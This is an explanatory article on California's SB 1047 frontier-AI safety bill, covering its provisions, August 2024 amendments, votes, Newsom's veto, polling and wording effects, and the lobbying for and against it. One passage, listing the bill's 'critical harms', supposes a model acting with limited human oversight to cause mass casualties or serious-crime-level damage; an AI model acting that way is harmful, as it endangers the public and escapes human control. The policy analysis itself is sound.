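# California's SB 1047: public support, industry lobbying and the 2024 veto

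## What was SB 1047, and how far did it get?

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that the state legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help or a cyberattack that brings down a power grid, and allowed the state to sue developers who did not. Congress had passed no comparable law. Because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its offices, it would in practice have covered most of the American AI industry.

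Most polls found majority support for SB 1047, while much of the AI industry campaigned against it. The bill is therefore a useful case for studying whether, in a democracy, a large but loosely attached public can prevail over what political scientists call a concentrated interest, a small group with so much at stake that it has strong reason to organise and spend money. The legislative record provides part of the answer by showing how much the bill still required after months of bargaining and how close its supporters came to the votes needed to override a veto.

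Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, was the bill's author, meaning the legislator who carried it. The bill also had three sponsors, which in California are outside organisations that help to draft and promote a bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI; Encode Justice, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy; and Economic Security California Action, which usually works on household incomes and corporate power. Wiener had first proposed the idea in September 2023 with SB 294, a statement of intent that he planned to flesh out later.

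### Which models and which harms

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the final text sent to the governor, defined a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. When Wiener introduced the bill, no publicly known model was that large. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further on new data, would have become responsible for a covered model of its own only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have raised or lowered the computing thresholds. The dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation, so a start-up with a small budget would have stayed outside the definition whatever the agency decided.

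The duties also applied to "covered model derivatives", meaning copies of a covered model, versions combined with other software, and some fine-tuned versions below the computing threshold. The original developer remained partly responsible for these derivatives.

Everything in the bill turned on the risk of "critical harm", which had four branches:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
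- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm done by other software to which the covered model had not materially contributed. It also didn't cover discrimination, deepfakes, lost jobs or breaches of privacy, the subjects of most other AI bills that year.

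### What a developer had to do

The first duties applied before training began. A developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and its derivatives. The shutdown requirement covered only what the developer controlled, so a company that had published its model did not need a way to switch off copies other people had downloaded. Wiener had narrowed the requirement after open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download, raised concerns.

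The developer also had to write its own safety and security protocol, which the state would then enforce. Most of the later obligations referred back to this protocol. It had to set out the developer's protections, its procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions under which it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year and publish a copy. It could cut trade secrets and material dangerous to public safety from the published copy, but the attorney general could ask to see the whole document.

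Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a critical harm, keep records that would let a third party repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The limit on internal use matters because a laboratory may run its strongest model privately for months before releasing it.

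Once a model was in use, the bill required its developer to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. These included theft of the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model) if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. From 1 January 2026, the bill also required the developer to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior executive had to sign an annual statement of compliance.

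The bill would have barred companies from stopping employees from taking concerns to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, and from punishing those who did. These protections also covered contractors and unpaid safety advisers. Employees needed only reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, not proof that the company had broken the law. This applied even to models too small for the bill's other rules. Companies would also have had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

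Under the bill, the attorney general was responsible for enforcement and could sue for penalties, damages and court orders. A court could impose a penalty if a violation led to death, injury, or theft of or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could be up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model just over the bill's $100 million threshold, the maximum was about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

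Two other parts of the bill dealt with computing power. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. It also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others who could not afford their own, which would preferably sit within the University of California. A 14-member consortium would first have drawn up a plan for CalCompute, but only if the legislature funded that work in a budget.

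### From introduction to the August amendments

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the California Legislature's April draft lists Senators Richard Roth and Henry Stern as coauthors. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) lists six favourable committee reports between April and August, three in each house. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May.

The important changes came on 15 August, when the bill cleared its last Assembly committee. Much of the pressure for them came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had sent Wiener a list of proposed amendments in July. Anthropic mainly wanted to limit the state's power to punish developers before any harm had occurred, and it opposed creating a new regulator. Wiener said he had accepted a number of the company's proposals, but not all of them.

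The March version of the bill, as summarized in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), would have created a state entity to oversee the development of powerful models, later known as the Frontier Model Division. The August amendments dropped the division and gave its work to the Government Operations Agency, an existing part of the state administration. The final text kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the AI industry, the open-source community, and experts on safety and weapons. The board would have had to approve the agency's regulations.

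A second amendment removed the penalty of perjury. The earlier wording required developers to certify their compliance and made false statements subject to criminal prosecution. Many people in the industry were alarmed that an engineer might go to prison for a false certification. The final version called for a signed statement from the chief technology officer or someone more senior, and replaced the criminal penalty with civil liability.

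The amendment on lawsuits weakened the bill most. Before August, the attorney general could have sought civil penalties from a developer for neglecting its safety duties even if nothing had gone wrong. Afterwards, those penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat. The enrolled text still let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, an order to comply or to stop, before anyone was hurt, so some accounts go too far in saying the amendment ended lawsuits before a disaster. But losing the earlier penalties matters in a law about rare catastrophes, because a developer that cuts corners will usually not cause one and so will escape a fine.

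Wiener also replaced the requirement that developers give "reasonable assurance" that their models posed no unreasonable risk, which critics read as close to a guarantee. The amended bill instead required "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, which means taking the precautions a sensible developer would take and does not require certainty. The bill listed considerations for a court to weigh, including the quality of the company's safety protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models. That comparison would have let the industry's own practice shape the legal standard over time.

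The same round of amendments added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, in response to the complaint that a small firm adapting someone else's model might be treated as the developer of a covered model.

The bill that reached the governor was a compromise that one of the leading AI companies had helped to shape. It kept the protocol, the audits, the whistleblower protections and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, but dropped the new agency and the harshest penalties.

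### The final votes

The Assembly voted 48 to 16 for the bill on 28 August, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). The vote did not split neatly by party, as seven Democrats voted against the bill and two Republicans voted for it. Another thirteen members had answered the roll that morning but did not vote on the bill.

Because the Assembly had changed the text, the bill went back to the Senate on 29 August for a vote on the amendments. Wiener told his colleagues that the Assembly had "significantly narrowed requirements imposed on developers", and the Senate voted without debate. Most sources give the result as 30 to 9, but in CalMatters' *Senate Floor*, the news organisation's transcript of the session, the presiding senator announces 29 to 9. A vote was probably added after the announcement. California legislators can adjust their votes when the outcome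 stays the same, and the Assembly's journal for the previous day records several such changes on other bills. The difference did not affect the outcome, since a bill of this kind needs only 21 votes in the Senate. Opposition had grown from one senator in May to nine, although the bill had become weaker.

### The veto and the missing override

According to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), the bill reached Newsom on 9 September. A California governor can sign a bill, veto it by returning it with objections, or do nothing, in which case it becomes law without a signature. The deadline for bills passed at the end of the 2024 session was 30 September. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, objecting chiefly in his message to how it singled out models by their size and cost.

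A vetoed bill returns to the house where it began, and the legislature can still enact it if two thirds of the members of each house vote to override. The fraction applies to all seats, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. An override needs 54 of 80 votes in the Assembly and 27 of 40 in the Senate. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024) prints the Senate number above Newsom's message.

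The August votes were close to what an override would have required. The Senate had passed the bill with two or three more votes than needed, but the Assembly was six short. Seven of the thirteen Assembly members who sat out the vote were Democrats, and two more Democrats were absent because of illness, so supporters could in theory have found six more votes without winning over anyone who had voted against the bill.

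But voting for a bill is politically much easier for a legislator than voting to overrule a governor. Democrats held more than two thirds of the seats in both houses, and an override would have meant a public defeat for a governor of their own party. California's legislature had not overridden any governor's veto in more than four decades. Members had also finished their regular business on 31 August and would have had to return to hold a vote. The Senate's file routinely listed vetoed Senate bills, each followed by the question of whether it should become law despite the governor's objections, and SB 1047 was number 62 on that list. The last action recorded in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) is "Consideration of Governor's veto pending", dated 29 September. The legislature had until 30 November to act, and neither house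 held a vote.

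## How strong was public support, and how was it expressed?

By the time Newsom vetoed SB 1047, pollsters had asked voters about it at least eight times. All but one of the polls found a majority in favour, but nearly all of them came from organisations that had taken a side.

The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned the earliest poll, reported in David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours strict regulation of AI, ran three more over the summer. It announced the first two in *New Poll* and *Poll*, and the magazine The American Prospect reported the third. Economic Security Project Action, the national counterpart of another sponsor, paid for a national YouGov survey and reported it in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

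Unlike the other polls, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), a memo by a partner at the polling firm Bold Decision, reported more opposition than support. The memo names no client, but the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposed the bill, promoted the results and answered questions about them. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* presents a poll whose questions a supporter and a critic of the bill wrote together.

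| Poll | Who ran or paid for it | Dates (2024) | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | 77% support |
| AIPI, first poll | AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 California voters | 59% to 20% |
| AIPI, second poll | AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | 65% to 25% |
| Bold Decision | Client not named; the Chamber promoted it | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% to 46% |
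| AIPI, third poll | AIPI | late August | California voters | 70% support |
| YouGov | Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | 78% support; 80% for signing |
| Joint poll | AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% to 25% |

Support was highest on the questions that gave people the least reason to object. David Binder Research asked voters about a proposal for companies building the most powerful AI systems to test them before release and add "reasonable safeguards" if the tests showed a danger of catastrophe. The question mentioned no costs or opposing arguments. Of the voters polled, 55 per cent were strongly in favour, and even among Republicans 73 per cent approved. YouGov used almost the same description four months later, but its sample was national, so its results are weak evidence of Californians'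 views in particular.

AIPI's July question also included the opponents' argument that the bill would create needless red tape, drive companies out of the state, and hit small and open-source developers hardest. With that argument included, support fell to 59 per cent, with 22 per cent unsure. In AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), 71 per cent of Democrats were in favour, compared with 44 per cent of Republicans, while 33 per cent of Republicans were opposed.

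Supporters of the bill emphasised one subgroup in that survey, tech workers, who backed it by 64 per cent to 17. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, put the figure near the top of its announcement, *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024). But judging by the detailed breakdown in AIPI (2024), tech workers made up roughly a tenth of the sample, or about a hundred people, so the margin of error for the subgroup was at least ten points. The subgroup also included tech workers of every kind, few of whom would have been building frontier models. The result makes it unlikely that the industry's workforce was solidly against the bill, but it doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

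Support in AIPI's three polls went from 59 to 65 and then 70 per cent, but these figures may not reflect a steady rise in public support. The first increase is about the size of the polls' margins of error, and opposition rose by five points as well. The American Prospect quotes the late-August question as a bare description of the bill, without the arguments for and against that were included in July. If that was the whole question, the change in wording may explain some of the second increase.

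The early-August poll also asked about amendments that Anthropic was then seeking. Only 17 per cent of voters agreed that the law should hold companies liable only after a catastrophe, while 69 per cent wanted it to enforce safety standards beforehand. Voters also favoured keeping the Frontier Model Division, by 56 per cent to 16. Less than two weeks later, Wiener largely gave way on both points. AIPI designed these questions to defend the existing text, and few respondents can have had a settled view on a proposed state office. Still, in the available polling, majorities opposed the biggest changes that industry pressure brought to the bill.

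### The effect of wording

Polls on SB 1047 showed an unusually large question wording effect, which is a change in results caused by how a question describes a proposal rather than by a change in opinion.

Just before asking about the bill, Bold Decision told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. It then told them that the bill would create a new state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". It added that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars if they failed to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state and take jobs with them. The question did not mention safety testing, weapons, cyberattacks or any other reason for the bill.

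The Chamber told The American Prospect that the wording came directly from the bill and drew attention to its financial penalties. That defense is partly fair, because the bill still included a new regulator when Bold Decision did its interviews, and fines could have reached tens of millions of dollars. But the $100 million threshold excluded most companies that people would think of as small startups, and developers would have followed their own safety protocols, not orders on how to build their models. Wiener called the poll a "push poll", but that term strictly means a campaign call disguised as a survey, and this was a real survey with a loaded question.

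The joint poll followed from a dispute over earlier polling. Daniel Colson, AIPI's executive director, wrote it with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who had criticised the bill. Their question listed the bill's main provisions, including safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It then gave the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry and damage open-source AI, followed by the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

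On the Chamber's preferred question, 28 per cent of respondents supported the bill and 46 per cent opposed it, a net support of minus 18 points. On the joint question, asked about five weeks apart from the Chamber's, 62 per cent supported it and 25 per cent opposed it, a net support of plus 37 and a difference of 55 points between the two polls.

The difference in wording probably explains most of the 55-point gap between the two polls. Wiener had amended the bill in between, and the two firms used different samples and answer options. But AIPI had found net support of plus 40 only four days before Bold Decision started its interviews. A real change of opinion would have had to erase that lead within a week and then restore nearly all of it by mid-September. The 55 points are still not an exact measure of the wording effect, which would have required an experiment that put each question to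 a random half of one sample.

Even the joint question reflects choices about which arguments to include and how to order them. Its argument against the bill concerned open-source AI, a specialist concern, rather than the Chamber's simpler argument about jobs. The supporters' case came last, so respondents would have read it just before answering.

Support was weaker elsewhere in the same survey. When respondents were given a fuller set of arguments, 54 per cent sided with the supporters and 28 per cent with the opponents. When they also learned who was on each side, the split was 48 to 33. Among Democrats, 68 per cent backed the bill in the first question, but only 50 per cent sided with its supporters after reading that opponents included Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, and London Breed, San Francisco's mayor. The later questions asked which side people agreed with, not whether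 they wanted the bill, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a well-funded opposition with familiar Democratic names could have narrowed the lead.

After reading a short account that a critic had helped write, likely voters in the joint poll favoured the bill by more than two to one, with majorities among Democrats, independents and Republicans. The poll did not show how many had already heard of SB 1047, how firmly they held their view, or whether it would affect how they voted.

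### Did voters care?

Political scientists call this last quality salience, or how much an issue matters to voters when they judge politicians, as distinct from which side they favour. The evidence is limited and mostly points to low salience.

The most direct evidence comes from a question in AIPI's July survey about voting for a state representative who had supported the bill. Thirty-eight per cent of respondents said they would be more likely to vote for that representative, 16 per cent said less likely, and 47 per cent said it would make no difference. Among Republicans, 30 per cent said more likely and 25 per cent less likely. These figures suggest a reward for supporting the bill, but people tend to overstate how much any single issue will affect their vote. The respondents had also just answered a dozen questions about AI, and nothing had prompted them to think about rent, crime or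 schools.

Many opinions in the same survey were tentative. Some 22 per cent of respondents answered "not sure" on the bill itself, 34 per cent on whether Newsom should sign it, and 38 per cent on how legislators should vote. They had all read a description of the bill a few minutes earlier.

Other figures are weaker evidence of public interest than they seem. David Binder Research found that 86 per cent of voters considered AI safety rules an important priority for California, but it did not ask them to rank those rules against other priorities. Rosenblatt found that 87 per cent had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about artificial intelligence, but that question was about AI in general, which was widely discussed by 2024, and not about SB 1047. AIPI, which had reason to play the issue up, wrote when it released the joint poll that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics".

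### Calls, letters and endorsements

If few voters were thinking about the bill, the people who contacted Newsom matter more. The fullest count comes from the bill's sponsors, in Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They reported that more than 4,000 supporters called the governor's office in September and more than 7,000 people signed a petition run by Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns against the large technology companies. California had over 22 million registered voters, so even if every caller was a different Californian, fewer than one voter in 5,000 called.

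The sponsors' coalition included organisations that could claim to speak for many more people, among them the California Federation of Labor Unions, the Service Employees International Union, the grocery workers' and iron workers' unions, and the Latino Community Foundation. The foundation's own poll put support among the state's Latino voters at 75 per cent.

Several other groups backed the bill late, for reasons only loosely tied to its contents. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024) describes letters from SAG-AFTRA, a performers' union with 160,000 members, and the National Organization for Women, which has about 500,000. SAG-AFTRA called the bill "a measured first step" and cited deepfake pornography and the theft of performers' likenesses, neither of which SB 1047 covered. The National Organization for Women argued that an AI catastrophe would hurt vulnerable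 groups most, and reminded Newsom that women had voted for him "time and time again". Fund Her, a political action committee that backs progressive women candidates, compared AI with social media, which it thought lawmakers had left alone for too long. ParentsTogether Action (2024), a parents' group, made much the same comparison in a letter on 17 September.

On 24 September more than 125 actors, directors and musicians, among them Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal and Shonda Rhimes, published a letter supporting SB 1047. They thanked Newsom for signing two bills that protected performers from digital copies of themselves, but wrote that SB 1047 was about "protecting everyone". They also wrote, "We voted for you", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024). The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* reports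 that several had helped Newsom fight off a recall election in 2021, and that Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. Newsom probably had more personal reason to listen to this group than to any of the bill's other public supporters. The Verge also noted that SAG-AFTRA had never before backed an AI bill outside its own industry.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work that underlies modern AI, also endorsed the bill. On 7 August they wrote to state leaders with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. The four called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). They pointed out that it required no licence, let companies assess their own risks, and did not make them automatically liable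 if a disaster occurred. Some investors had dismissed the risks as science fiction. The four replied that, if so, companies should not mind being responsible for preventing them. Other prominent researchers opposed the bill, so Newsom could not simply defer to the experts.

### The employees' letter

On 9 September, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI published a statement urging Newsom to sign the bill. They argued that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their view that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and put reasonable safeguards in place, which countered the complaint that the bill demanded the impossible.

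Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* cites a *San Francisco Standard* count of 37 signatories who then worked for companies that opposed the bill, with 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The rest included former employees and staff of Anthropic and xAI, whose leaders had been more favourable towards the bill. Some people signed anonymously, though Tech.co gives no number for them. They had reason to be cautious, because OpenAI had until recently made departing staff choose between keeping their vested shares and being free to criticise the company.

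The named signatories included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic; Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control very advanced AI; Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and criticised it publicly; and Hinton, who had worked at Google. Several were already well known for warning about AI risk.

The 37 are the most telling signatories, because they publicly contradicted their own employers and stood to gain little from it. But their companies employed many thousands of people, and we can't know from a petition what the others thought. Open dissent of this kind has since become far more common. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on a July 2026 statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development. Senior executives were among those who signed the statement,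 which had more than ten times as many signatories as the 2024 letter.

### Was it a grassroots campaign?

SB 1047 did not begin as a grassroots campaign, meaning one that ordinary people start and largely run themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a supporter's account based partly on anonymous sources in the campaign, traces the idea to San Francisco gatherings where Wiener met researchers, entrepreneurs and activists who worried about AI. It credits the three sponsors with much of the bill's detail and support. The public was receptive but had not asked for this law, and the first public poll came three months after Wiener introduced the bill.

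The bill's sponsors also organised much of the later activity. On their campaign page, *Help spread the word!*, they asked online creators to record short videos calling on Newsom to sign, and offered talking points, a draft script and feedback. They also wrote that "80% of Americans" supported the regulation, a loose paraphrase of the YouGov result.

Critics concentrated on the money and ideas behind the Center for AI Safety. The centre has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Many of its members regard AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity. *The past and future of AI safety*, published on From the New World by an opponent of the bill, puts the centre's funding from Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, at nearly $10 million by the time Wiener turned to it. After inquiries from Wiener and other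 policymakers, the centre then set up its Action Fund to do more direct policy work. An earlier post on From the New World complained more crudely that "Doomer billionaires" were paying the salaries of a co-sponsor.

The $10 million was the centre's total from that funder, not the campaign's budget. But the centre did depend on the funder, which makes it harder to describe the dispute as citizens against money. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* adds that the centre drafted the bill "in all but name". This is a weaker complaint, since drafting is a normal part of a sponsor's role.

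Ball wrote after the veto that Encode Justice, the youth-led sponsor, had recruited the actors, that they knew little about catastrophic risk, and that some of them did not even believe in it. He thought they would have supported anything that hurt AI. Some evidence supports this. In a video urging Newsom to sign, the comedian Adam Conover dismissed much talk of a "robot uprising" as marketing, and SAG-AFTRA's own letter focused on deepfakes. But a person in touch with the celebrities told The Verge that one of the signatories had written the Hollywood letter and that many had read the whole bill.

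People recruited to support a bill can still be sincere, and they may reasonably back a safety law because they distrust the companies it would bind. In the David Binder Research poll, 66 per cent of voters did not trust AI companies to pay enough attention to safety. This gave the sponsors a large audience, but the distrust was directed at the industry in general, and it took professional organisers to get even a small share of distrustful voters to call about the bill.

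## Who opposed the bill, and how did they fight it?

The opponents of SB 1047 included venture capital firms, start-up founders, three of the leading AI developers, open-source groups and several famous computer scientists. Most of them already had lawyers, lobbyists and trade associations, while the bill's sponsors had to find and organise their public supporters. Investors were the loudest opponents, though the bill would have exempted most of their companies.

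### What the opponents stood to lose

Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led the public campaign. Its letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), puts the firm's committed capital at more than $35 billion and its AI investments at nearly 100 companies. Some of these companies build on models that larger firms publish for anyone to use. Even those with no duties under the bill would have lost a cheap alternative to paying OpenAI or Google if the bill had made Meta reluctant to publish its Llama models. Y Combinator, which funds and advises new start-ups, had a similar interest. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that over 140 companies signed Y Combinator's letter of protest.

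Meta, Google and OpenAI, which would have had to write the protocols, pay for the audits and face enforcement by the attorney general, also opposed the bill. Meta was the most exposed because it could not recall a published model or control what people did with it. Trade associations including TechNet, the Chamber of Progress, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce represented the wider industry. The California Chamber of Commerce also promoted the one poll unfavourable to the bill.

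Open-source organisations had less money at stake. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, feared that the bill would shut out small developers. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was more sympathetic. In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), he agreed with the aim of making developers accountable, but said that public bodies, charities and groups of researchers also train large models.

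The academic opponents included Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor known for her work on computer vision. Researchers at the University of California and Caltech wrote open letters against the bill. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, opposed it too, but he was also Meta's chief AI scientist.

Li had a less visible connection to the industry. She argued in a *Fortune* op-ed that the bill would devastate open-source development. According to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a highly critical account of Andreessen Horowitz's campaign, she did not mention that the firm had invested in her $1 billion AI company. The investment was relevant to readers, but it does not prove that money shaped her opinion, which many other researchers shared.

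AI companies disagreed about the bill. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that regulation of this kind was premature and that the industry should first agree on its own safety policies. After Wiener adopted many of the company's amendments in August, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said Anthropic was not certain of this. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would probably have had to comply, also supported the bill.

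### The main objections

Opponents objected most to making developers responsible for what other people did with their models. Y Combinator argued that responsibility should rest "with those who abuse these tools". Mozilla president Mark Surman said in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* that a developer might run every proper safety test and still be liable after someone else modified the model. He compared this to banning the production of raw materials because someone might make something dangerous from them.

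Supporters replied that the duty had limits. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that a company that did enough fine-tuning took over responsibility for the result. The original developer faced a fine only if it had failed to take reasonable care and the failure contributed to the harm. Wiener (2024) added in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer for negligence. Andreessen Horowitz answered that software contracts often block negligence claims for purely financial losses. But that limit gives little protection against claims for deaths or physical destruction, which were the bill's main concern.

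The objection still had merit for open models. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so a developer taking reasonable care might have to decide against publishing a very dangerous model. Supporters saw this as the purpose of the bill. Opponents doubted that such dangers were real enough to justify losing the benefits of open release.

Many critics also found the bill too vague. Developers would have had to guard against "unreasonable risk" before anyone had agreed on how to measure it, and Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that auditors had no standard tests to apply. Daniel Jeffries, who ran an AI start-up, complained to Goldman about "a small unelected board implementing vague safety standards on a whim". Wiener asked his critics to suggest better wording. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told a member of Congress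 that legislators who waited for completely clear standards would never act. Courts routinely apply "reasonable care" to new technologies, but usually after an accident, whereas developers would have had to guess its meaning before releasing a product.

More fundamentally, the two sides disagreed about whether the law should regulate models at all, or only their uses. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted "zero liability at the model layer" and stronger action against malicious users. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), he compared models to databases and argued that they let criminals work faster without giving them fundamentally new methods of attack. In its letter, the firm noted that federal law already prohibits biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Ng preferred rules against specific abuses such as deepfake pornography.

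Wiener replied that other bills covered those abuses. The legislature had begun the session with more than 50 bills on AI, including several on deepfakes and one on automated decisions. Wiener also cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who expected that advanced models would soon be able to create new pathogens. The dispute depended largely on whether this prediction was right. If models give people dangerous abilities they would otherwise lack, punishing an attacker afterwards is a poor substitute for testing the model beforehand, but if not, the bill would have imposed costs for little benefit.

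OpenAI argued that Congress should set the rules, because a patchwork of state laws would burden companies that operate nationally. Wiener answered that, apart from the law against TikTok, Congress had not passed major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks". Andreessen Horowitz made a constitutional version of OpenAI's argument, saying that federal courts can strike down state laws that burden interstate trade far more than they benefit the state. The firm also noted that the bill was not limited to developers doing business in California, although Wiener said it was. The final definition of a developer had no such limit either, so the courts might have had to decide how far the law reached.

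### Which claims were true?

Some of the campaign's most alarming claims were false, and others described wording that Wiener had already changed. LegiPlex has copies of the 8 April draft, the 5 June draft and the final text, which show how much the disputed provisions changed.

| Provision | April draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, or follow stricter rules | "Reasonable assurance", which "does not mean full certainty" | Reasonable care |
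| Developer's certification | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, no perjury clause |
| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives on devices held by "a person" | Copies held by the original developer or a computing cluster, with an exception for some licensed models | Only what the developer controls |
| Minimum training cost | None | $100 million | $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning |
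| Federal technical guidance | Developers must implement it | Developers must implement it | Developers must consider it |

Y Combinator's letter, quoted in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024), falsely warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate" misuse. Perjury requires knowingly lying, so a wrong prediction would not qualify. The June draft also excused good-faith errors about whether a model was exempt from the stricter rules, provided the developer reported the error and stopped using the model until it complied.

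Andreessen Horowitz later argued more carefully that executives would have to swear to uncertain risk estimates, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every imaginable danger, which would make the statements less informative. This was a reasonable criticism of the July draft.

Midha's claim that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for dangerous purposes was also false. He made it two weeks after the June draft had expressly ruled out requiring certainty. The April wording was stricter, but it still allowed a developer who could not exclude a hazardous capability to train the model by following the fuller safety rules. In early July the Assembly removed the exemption that had prompted much of this argument.

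The shutdown claim began as a fair reading of the bill. The April draft referred to copies held by "a person", not specifically the developer, so open-source developers could fear having to switch off models on other people's computers. Wiener narrowed the provision in June and again in July. Andreessen Horowitz still found a gap in August, because the July text exempted derivatives outside the developer's control but not covered models themselves. The final text exempted both. By the time Li's op-ed appeared in August, the fear that the "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI was mostly out of date.

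Whether the bill burdened start-ups is more a matter of judgement. The April draft had no minimum cost and covered any model that performed about as well as a 2024 model above the computing threshold, so cheaper models could eventually have qualified. From June onwards, the $100 million minimum excluded nearly all small companies. Andreessen Horowitz objected that many AI start-ups had raised more than that, but the minimum applied only to the computing cost of training a single model.

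Two of the firm's other arguments about thresholds were mistaken. In its letter, the firm cited three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations as a sign of how quickly the bill would cover more models, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Midha argued that more efficient training would bring many more models under the bill, but an equally capable model that took less computing power to train would have been more likely to fall below the threshold. Start-ups could still have suffered indirectly if large companies had stopped publishing models, and nobody could know in 2024 how likely that was.

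Supporters made errors too. In July, Wiener wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". At that point, the bill allowed penalties without any catastrophe, and even the final version let the state seek a court order before harm occurred.

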